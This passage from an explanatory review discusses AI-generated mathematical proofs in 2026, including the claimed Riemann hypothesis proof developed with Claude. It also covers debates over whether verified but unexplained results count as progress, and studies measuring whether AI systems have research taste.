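The order m, also called the multiplicity, makes the bound strong. Mathematicians check the order by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so using Stepanov's idea on the actual Riemann hypothesis requires a substitute for the derivative.

At Alpöge's direction, he and Claude first tried to join two very different ideas that both appeared in a simplified, or "toy", setting. One of the ideas was new and had shocked him. He then guided Claude to a situation in number theory that resembled the toy setting. The ideas from the toy setting led them to try theta lifts, a known way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. They could imitate multiplicity by applying one lift after another, with each lift standing in for one unit.

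Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, which means a thousand lifts in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and said there were tens of such moments. He also said Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, where the argument relied on a branch of number theory in which he has little expertise.

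So the proof started from the human's analogy, and Claude contributed at least one idea that astonished him. A chain that grows with the size of the problem may well be a new technique, if other people find uses for it. The main source for this account, though, is an Anthropic employee recalling several exhausting weeks, and he admits that he hasn't yet mastered the whole argument. His list of milestones begins with a result in OpenAI's release of October 6, so some of what he brought to Claude probably came from another company's AI.

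The proof's enormous length is a poor guide to how many ideas it contains. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still assumes thirteen steps without proof. Until specialists have worked through those steps, any judgement of the proof's originality is provisional.

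In March, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, had predicted that solving such a problem would likely take either a new type of mathematics or a bridge between subjects that nobody had linked. Tony Zador recalls this remark in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. If so, Tao's second possibility, a new bridge between subjects, came true.

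### Five pages on invariant subspaces

An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Operators on ordinary three-dimensional space always leave some line or plane invariant. For most of a century, mathematicians didn't know whether the same holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that physicists use for quantum mechanics. On December 2, Anthropic published a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. Alexander Antipov noted in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the proof is five pages long and had passed a machine check.

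Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) repeated the check with three proof checkers. The auditors paid special attention to the kind of space. Mathematicians built similar counterexamples decades ago in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so a careless formal statement could have described a known result. The Lean statement does concern Hilbert space.

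The earlier counterexamples also make it hard to judge how new the result is. Claude's operator consists of many small blocks that shift vectors along. If this design adapts one from a Banach space, the proof combines known ideas in a new way, or perhaps applies a known technique with great skill. Otherwise, the technique could be new. The proof's five pages leave little room for a new theory, but a short proof can still contain a new idea, as Cantor's half-page diagonal argument did. No specialist appears to have published an assessment yet.

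### Counterexamples and fields

Three of the cases so far are counterexamples. One object that violates a general claim is enough to refute it, and a long enough search might find that object without much understanding. Proving that a claim holds in every case seems to require more understanding.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this. He or she ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was resolved, and by whom. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The October release has nearly the same share, 78 out of 372. So AI doesn't lean towards counterexamples more than people do, although the examples that reach the news may.

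By the same count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. That implies a rate at least 60 times the old one for this kind of problem. Ranking problems by mentions favours old ones with well-known names. The pace can't last, since the whole list would run out in less than two years. The count also doesn't distinguish solutions that introduced an idea from those that didn't.

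Zador, a neuroscientist, instead examined whether AI proofs range over more areas of mathematics than human ones, as he had heard mathematicians say. With Claude's help, he compared five proofs that exist in Lean. Two are AI results of 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The three human results are Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and a 2023 result in combinatorics by Gowers, Tao and two colleagues. Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, assigned each Lean file to a field, and measured how widely each proof's steps spread across the fields.

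The Riemann proof ranked highest on both of Zador's measures. Its steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. But Zador compared only five proofs, sorted the steps automatically, and used a cruder method for Fermat and Navier–Stokes than for the rest. The Riemann proof was also by far the longest, and a longer proof has more chances to move into other fields. His map is consistent with the mathematicians' impression but is only weak evidence for it.

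### Is recombination a lesser kind of thinking?

| Result | Grade | Whose judgement supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance counterexample | New combination | Quanta Magazine's account of the proof; Epoch AI would say known technique |
| Sphere-packing bound | Known technique | Miller, who says the central argument was his |
| Group that is not sofic | New combination | Fournier-Facio and Thom |
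| Quasi-Riemann theorem | New combination | The paper's description of itself, as reported by Leech and colleagues |
| Two solutions that use Sauer's trick | New combination | Sauer |
| Riemann hypothesis | New combination, possibly a new technique | Alpöge, for the chain of lifts; Zador, for the absence of a new kind of mathematics |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | Undecided | No published verdict |

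Most of these results are new combinations, but so are most human proofs. A critic like Wolf could say that he expected this of AI, yet Sauer repeats a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. Wiles built his proof on other people's work linking Fermat's equation to elliptic curves, but he also needed a new technique, which he worked out with Richard Taylor and which number theorists have used ever since. Proofs as important as his often contain a new technique. Among the AI results, only the √X chain is a serious candidate for containing one so far, and the others are too recent for anyone to be sure.

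"Patience" describes only part of what the models do. As calculated earlier, a field with 1,000 concepts has about half a million pairs to try. Thirty-five fields of that size together have about 612 million pairs, nearly all of which join different fields. A specialist in one field never sees most of these, so breadth is an advantage. But a typical result in the October release took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. That is too few to list all the pairs, let alone test them, so the model must have had some way to pick out the promising ones.

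For this reason, Zador's comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, seems wrong. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo is a closer match because it used learned judgement to decide where to search. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's "Move 37".

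Anthropic's published records of earlier work on the zeta function, from August, show both patience and judgement. They list more than a dozen approaches that its AI tried and abandoned, including one that produced a theorem nobody then used. *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of a single AI agent that worked for three and a half hours. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop a particular idea for limiting where the zeros can lie. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way to pursue a result by a route that its instructions hadn't suggested. Human researchers would recognise that way of working. However, Anthropic chose which transcript to publish, so it may not be typical.

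None of the results in the table introduced a theory or concept that changed which questions mathematicians ask. This is the sceptics' strongest remaining argument, but the evidence for it is thin because every case began with someone else's question. A model asked to prove a given statement gets no credit for inventing a definition that clarifies a whole subject. Bessis's second-best theorem suggests that much of the hard work can lie in such definitions, which a list of open problems doesn't measure.

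There is also a risk of circular reasoning. If people decide after every proof that the problem can't have needed deep insight, since a machine solved it, then no proof could ever count against them. The history of Stepanov's method shows how hard it is to know in advance what a problem needs. André Weil first proved the theorem in the 1940s, and rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. Twenty years later, Stepanov showed for many cases, and others soon showed in general, that one could manage without them. The problem hadn't strictly needed Weil's theory, which proved immensely valuable anyway. (Whether mathematics loses something when AI takes the shorter route is a separate question.)

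The fair test is a problem that people named beforehand. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that one could dismiss the earlier successes as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. That objection doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out for decades as the sign to watch for. Its proof is strong evidence against the claim that only human insight can solve the hardest posed problems, though a human did provide the starting analogy.

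### The problems that AI did not solve

OpenAI chose to publish results for only about one in ten of the problems it posed for its October release. The other problems don't necessarily require human insight. For comparison, here are the success rates that developers and observers reported during the year.

| When | Who tried | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
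| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| August 2026 | Various AI systems | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |

The problem sets differ too much for the table to show a trend. DeepMind's problems were Erdős problems, many of them obscure, whereas Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's as major. The 50 are from Epoch AI's collection. The newsletter Understanding AI, which reported that figure, said the three solved were among the less interesting.

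The October results give no sign that AI does worse on important problems, which we would expect if it were solving only easy ones. They include 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), or 18%, about double the rate for the whole set. That comparison assumes that OpenAI tried all 500, counts partial solutions, and relies on a ranking that language models produced. OpenAI may also have tried harder on famous problems. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked through the October list for his field and found almost all of its major open problems there. He was relieved not to find the Whitehead conjecture.

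AI's past failures have also been a poor guide to what it could solve later. In August, Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, and noted that the model had failed on the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a prize of a million dollars each. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved less than four months later. Many of the October attempts may have failed only because they used too little computing, since an average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. The quasi-Riemann theorem did not come from that standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing.

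Some of the failures probably do reflect the limits of known ideas. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that people would learn nothing from most of the problems one could pose, because the problems lead nowhere or are either too easy or impossible for known techniques. Among the 3,600 or so that remain, the problems that are fruitful but out of reach of known techniques would be the ones that need a new concept. Nobody outside OpenAI can identify them, because the company has published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the solved problems. Wilton also complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the original set of problems.

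## Whether a result nobody understands counts as scientific progress

By December 2026, AI systems had added hundreds of checked theorems to mathematics in about half a year, and nobody could yet explain why many of them are true. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether progress has accelerated enormously or much less, depending on whether they count theorems or what mathematicians have learned.

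### Knowledge and understanding

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never gives a reason. They use it to separate two accounts of progress. On the knowledge account, science progresses by accumulating established truths and methods that work, so every answer from the oracle is progress. On the understanding account, which they take from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, science progresses when people grasp how to explain or predict more of the world. People have to reach this understanding themselves, whereas they can gain knowledge by taking someone's word for it.

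Heidari and Mohseni favour the understanding account. They call a result "verified" once somebody has checked it by a method the field accepts, and "understood" once people in the field can also explain, defend and challenge it, and can pass those abilities on. Until a result is understood, they count it only as potential progress.

Mathematicians used to have little reason to choose between these accounts, because whoever proved a theorem nearly always understood the proof. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became central only because it was the one practical way to check intuitions at scale. Lean can now do that checking, which leaves open what else mathematicians wanted from proofs.

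### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible. A mathematician who follows a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, since she could in principle check every step herself. She also learns ideas that she can discuss, teach and use elsewhere. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean, which he produced with Claude, give her no such ideas. But she can run the checker on her own computer, which arguably takes less trust than relying on two anonymous referees.

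The Lean file is plainly a proof under an older definition. Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. His definition doesn't mention a reader. But Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that being correct in this formal sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians.

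The history of the four-colour theorem supports them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found a fatal mistake in it eleven years later, but he used Kempe's method of swapping colours along a chain of regions to prove that five are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used the method again in 1976 to prove the theorem, with a computer checking more cases than anyone could read. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians accepted that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program.

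Being readable is not enough either. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers using AI had reported problems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and showed that it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof established the theorem even though mathematicians couldn't read it, while Masullo's readable argument did not. It seems better to treat checking and explaining as separate achievements than to deny that Alpöge has a proof.

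Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, made much the same distinction on November 24. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," he told The Register. He did not doubt the result. Alpöge's proof passed all four tests for AI-written Lean proofs that Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

### Valuing digestion over discovery

In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao proposed changing what mathematicians reward. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and argues that it is inadequate for several reasons. That goal alone would reward false proofs, so mathematicians also have to verify each proof. A verified proof that nobody can follow teaches them little, so somebody has to write a clear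 exposition. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and use it in their own research, a process that depends on referees and journals.

Tao calls the last stage "canonicalization". Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", until it becomes part of what students learn. Galois's work on equations went through this process. The Paris Academy's referees found his manuscript unclear in 1831, Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and many students now learn the theory in a form that Emil Artin gave it about a century later. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. AI models depend on it too, because they learn mathematics from the textbooks it produces.

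Tao would give less credit for being first to prove something and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalization. In the past, solving problems also tended to produce new techniques, trained students and good textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a fair stand-in for them. He expects that number to become a worse measure once AI companies aim at it directly. He also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he regards a proof nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

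By that standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it, since he said he hadn't mastered the surrounding mathematics. Alpöge partly shares Tao's outlook. McBurnett quotes him as saying that any real difficulty in mathematics shows that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", meaning that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

### Using a theorem before anyone can explain it

The case against Tao's priorities is that people can use a true theorem long before anyone explains it. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original claim about the zeta function to a whole family of similar functions. A later refinement of the test needs at most about 950,000 quick checks for a 300-digit number. Alpöge's proof covers the form of the hypothesis that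 the test requires, so the answers are now guaranteed, and people can rely on them without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

However, the practical gain is small, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and programmers already used tests like Miller's. When nearly everyone already believes a claim, certainty is not the main thing people want from a proof.

As a stronger example, McBurnett reports that within ten days the AI company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for further number systems, though Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems that it hasn't checked in Lean. If AI systems can learn a new argument well enough to extend it, the time people need to understand it may not hold back the supply of theorems.

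Heidari and Mohseni define the aim of science as human understanding, so an AI's own grasp of the argument would not count toward it. One practical reason they give is that until people can independently confirm that AI is reliable, someone has to understand its results well enough to catch mistakes. But Lean already catches nearly all the mistakes in a proof, even if nobody understands it. In pure mathematics, the main remaining argument is therefore that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Many mathematicians accept this, but no measurement can settle it.

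### Two weeks of explaining the Riemann proof

Tao's stages are a way to judge how far the digestion of the Riemann proof had come by December 4, two weeks after its release.

| Stage | What had happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Proof generation | Alpöge released the Lean proof with a four-page note | November 20 |
| Verification | Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it | November 21 |
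| Exposition | Mathematicians published a shorter version and several guides, with gaps | From about November 25 |
| Acceptance | Experts had begun lecturing on it | December 1 |
| Canonicalization | Not begun | |

Verification took a day and, as *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes, finished before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

The proof's size was a smaller obstacle than it looked. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had inflated the proof partly as a joke. A written version would have come to about 60,000 pages, not the 250,000 he first announced. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Deleting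 unused code would have removed only about 8%, far less than Luke Sernau's team removed by rewriting the proof. The team also published a longer version for people to read, at about 300,000 lines.

AI wrote much of the explanation too. Michael Rubinstein directed Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to write his 265-page guide and then produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it does not prove.

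Thanks to this work, mathematicians can now say how the proof fits together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into three parts. The first shows that certain sums over the primes can't grow too large in one direction. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would push those sums past that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses symmetry to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2. Specialists understand the second and third parts well. The first contains the chains of theta lifts and nearly all the difficulty, so an answer to Buzzard's "why" would have to come from there.

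A fluent guide could also explain the wrong argument. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. Naskręcki guards against this by linking each step of his atlas to the Lean code. Tao complains instead that AI tends to explain trivial points at length and new ideas too briefly. But he also cites a trial from the spring in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven problems, at least one system's solution needed no more than minor revisions.

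Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hadn't decided whether to pay. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era".

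Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, which would not be unusual even for a human proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians finished writing full accounts of it only around 2006. So far the Riemann proof supports the view that explanation can follow a proof and that AI can do much of the work, but the hardest part still lacks an explanation.

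### Predictions without explanations

Cutts (2026) writes in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one". AI separates these roles, as instruments did long ago in other sciences. People in those sciences are more used to relying on results they can't explain. For example, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works.

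Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an AI-designed drug once trials showed that it worked, with a label stating that nobody yet understood it. This answers much of the objection that insisting on understanding would lead to avoidable deaths. They admit that the objection still has some force, because money spent on explaining a drug that already works can't go towards finding another.

Unexplained results are riskier in the empirical sciences than in mathematics. A theorem holds in every case it covers, but a successful test shows only that a prediction holds in conditions like those of the test. In 2008, Google began estimating the spread of flu in the United States from people's searches. The estimates matched official figures well at first, but in early 2013 they were about twice as high. The program had learned which searches went with flu but not why people made them, so nobody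 could tell in advance when the link would weaken.

Explanations also apply more widely than predictions. The transformer described earlier predicted planetary orbits without learning the law of gravitation. It would presumably help little with the tides, which the same law explains. So in these sciences, understanding has practical value whether or not anyone enjoys it for its own sake.

### A hundred results, five digested

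A hypothetical field used to prove five results a year, and people understood all five. With AI it gains a hundred checked results a year, but people still understand only five. Progress is then twenty times faster on the knowledge account but no faster on the understanding account, and the number of results nobody understands grows by 95 a year.

Most people would probably give an undigested result some value. Let w be its value as a fraction of a digested one. The acceleration is then

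(5 + 95w) / 5 = 1 + 19w

If AI also triples the number of results that people understand, to fifteen a year, it becomes (15 + 85w) / 5, or 3 + 17w.

| Value of an undigested result (w) | Acceleration with 5 digested | Acceleration with 15 digested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (understanding account) | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 (knowledge account) | 20 | 20 |

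If only five are digested, a tenfold acceleration requires w to be almost one half. No single value of w suits every field. A drug that passes its trials is worth nearly as much to a patient even if nobody can explain how it works, so this dispute hardly affects Amodei's forecast of cures. For a proof of something mathematicians already believed, w may be close to zero. The count in which well-known problems were solved at 60 times the old rate is therefore a good measure of mathematical knowledge but not of understanding.

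Even if w is zero, the field can gain by choosing which results to digest. Suppose one result in twenty is worth ten ordinary ones. The old output of five a year was then worth 7.25 ordinary results on average. A hundred results would include about five of the valuable ones, and digesting only those would be worth 50. That is nearly a sevenfold acceleration, even though people digest no more results than before. But they would have to recognise the five valuable results before anyone had digested them.

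## Whether AI can choose good questions and recognise good ideas

Research taste includes choosing what to work on and recognising which results will matter before anyone has digested them. Many sceptics now think taste is what AI lacks. Wolf makes a version of this claim when he complains that models answer questions but don't ask them.

Taste becomes more valuable as ideas become cheaper. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing one stays high. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ideas, five of which are good, and a laboratory can test only ten. If it picks the ten at random, it finds 0.5 good ideas on average. If it tests the ten that a judge scores highest, it finds about 0.9 when the judge scores a good idea above a bad one 60% of the time, 1.4 at 70%,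 and 2.1 at 80%, which is about four times as many as by chance. These figures assume that the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of the same width. Better taste could therefore ease the bottleneck that experiments create, even if laboratories don't run more experiments or run them faster.

### Why taste is hard to teach and to measure

Reinforcement learning needs a score soon after each attempt, but scientific results often can't be scored for decades. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) describes how other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and how Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for it 29 years after he made it. A model trained on expert opinion in 1983 would have learned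 to reject his result.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used a faster substitute, ranking papers by how quickly they gathered citations. Citations arrive within months, but papers on fashionable subjects also gather them quickly.

Expert opinion is faster still, but experts disagree. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer shared that preference only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So a model that often disagrees with an expert may have poor taste, or it may disagree only as often as another expert would.

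### Ideas that looked better on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) is the best-known early test comparing ideas from AI and people. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred language-processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside an AI's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel.

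A year later, the same three researchers published *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers could see the results, their scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than their scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. The people who wrote the human ideas had presumably run similar projects before and knew what tends to go wrong. Reviewers couldn't easily see that difference from a page of text.

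Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI's ideas with what a field actually did next. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026. A language model summarised each idea under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge, also a language model, decided which headings matched. Rare matches count for more. If p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under a given heading, the heading has a weight of

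w = −log₂ p

A heading has a weight of 1 if half the papers match on it, and a weight of 5 if one in 32 do.

By this measure, the human papers covered only 11% to 14% of one another's content, depending on the area, and the AI proposals reached about 18% of that level. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers but seldom took the same approaches. They stayed well below the human level even with up to 17 times as many agents, which counts against the hope that many adequate researchers can replace a few good ones.

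A low score could also mean that the AI had good ideas that people had missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing where each came from. The AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. So missed ideas probably don't explain most of the gap. But at least four of the six models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models might do better. People writing in 2026 had also heard talks, read new papers and talked to colleagues after the cutoff for the literature given to the agents.

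### Thousands of scientists rate AI's hypotheses

Bao and colleagues ran a much larger test, in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They collected 121,640 preprints, papers posted before formal publication. From each one, an AI model extracted the research puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses. A filter discarded any puzzle or background that revealed too much about the hypotheses. The team then gave the remaining puzzles and backgrounds to 26 language models and asked each model to propose the same number of hypotheses as the authors had.

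For each paper, Bao and colleagues emailed five of these hypotheses to the scientists who wrote it. The scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and removing careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Few people are better placed to judge an answer to a puzzle than those who have just spent months or years on it, though they may also be attached to their own answer.

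The title refers first to a shortage of null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. An example would be that a sleeping pill does not harm memory, when most people in the field think it does. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in about 1 paper in 125, and every model did so significantly less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper, or letting them search the web, did not close the gap.

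This fits Wolf's picture of yes-men quite well. Bao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training text, since scientists seldom publish studies that found nothing. However, the human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have already known that there was no effect when they wrote their hypotheses. A programmer could also make any model produce null hypotheses by telling it to add "no effect" to every idea. It is harder to know where the absence of an effect would surprise people, because that requires a sense of what a field expects.

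The second finding supports those who expect more from AI. Older models that answer without first working through a problem produced hypotheses that resembled one another. Hypotheses from the seven reasoning models, which do work through it first, were as varied as the human authors'. So it's no longer safe to assume that language models can only return the consensus. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading models converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences, but the tasks were different, so the results need not conflict. Random guesses would also be varied, and neither result shows how many of the varied ideas were good.

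The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis was tied more closely to how probable they thought it was than to how novel, which is some evidence against the view that human taste favours bold ideas. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.12 points for novelty. They were also keener on hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated these as less novel. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, but they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

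Some of this caution is sensible, since a biologist who spends three years on an improbable idea may have nothing to show for it. Everyone in the survey also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the typical scientist may differ from the few who make great discoveries. But if ordinary scientists choose which of AI's ideas to test, many of the most original ones will never be tested. This supports the view that institutions determine how fast science advances.

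Bao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts that reported no null results had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then it rose. The timing is consistent with AI's influence, but the researchers couldn't tell which papers were based on ideas from AI. Zampa (2026) provides related evidence that AI research agents do better on topics that the literature already covers heavily, although an AI graded their work.

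### Teaching a small model what scientists like

AI did badly as a judge in the same study. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the scale that the authors had used. No model's ratings correlated with the authors' above 0.35 on any quality, so they accounted for at most about an eighth of the variation. Scientists marked weak ideas harshly, whereas the models scored almost everything somewhat above the middle. Two of the models also rated AI's hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave AI's hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, against 4.36 for the human ones.

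An AI scientist that relied on such a judge would approve most of its own ideas. But these three judges date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The researchers next trained a model of their own on the scientists' preferences. They started from Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, and had it learn a score r for each hypothesis. The probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 2 is then

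P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the scores are equal, P is 50%, and a one-point lead makes it 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' choices likely, with extra weight on large differences in rating. The table shows how often several judges picked the hypothesis the scientist had preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues' model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
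| Bao and colleagues' model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best ready-made model trained on human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The trained models beat the strongest existing judges by up to 27%. Their accuracy was also higher than the 61% agreement rate between conference reviewers, but the reviewers were judging whole papers, while the models were predicting which of two short hypotheses an author would prefer.

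This is the best evidence that training data can supply at least some taste. The training took surprisingly little data. Each scientist contributed four comparisons, so the survey provided about 21,000 at most, and the researchers set some of those aside for testing. A small model learned part of the scientists' taste from their choices, even though, as Polanyi pointed out, people can't state their taste.

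But the model learned scientists' tastes, including their preference for familiar ideas. A laboratory that used it to choose experiments would get the taste of the average biologist in 2026, perhaps applied more consistently. To do better, a model would have to learn from how ideas turned out, including the ones that failed. Bisht and colleagues describe an example from 2016, in which Raccuglia and co-workers trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds. The program then chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. Few fields have such records of failures, but more could keep them.

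### TASTE and its rerun

The newest models have also had trouble judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, all of which were about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

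Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of a colleague outside the pair only 53% of the time. Discussion raised the figure to 68% when people were confident. In the discussions, researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about how a technique would perform (23%) or gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty (21%). In another 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal.

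Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree on them 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the others scored no better than chance.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance. So the advances that let AI produce hundreds of proofs that autumn did not visibly improve results on this test.

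With 92 pairs, a model that only guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the differences between models mean very little. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but its size is uncertain, especially since the 92 pairs involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

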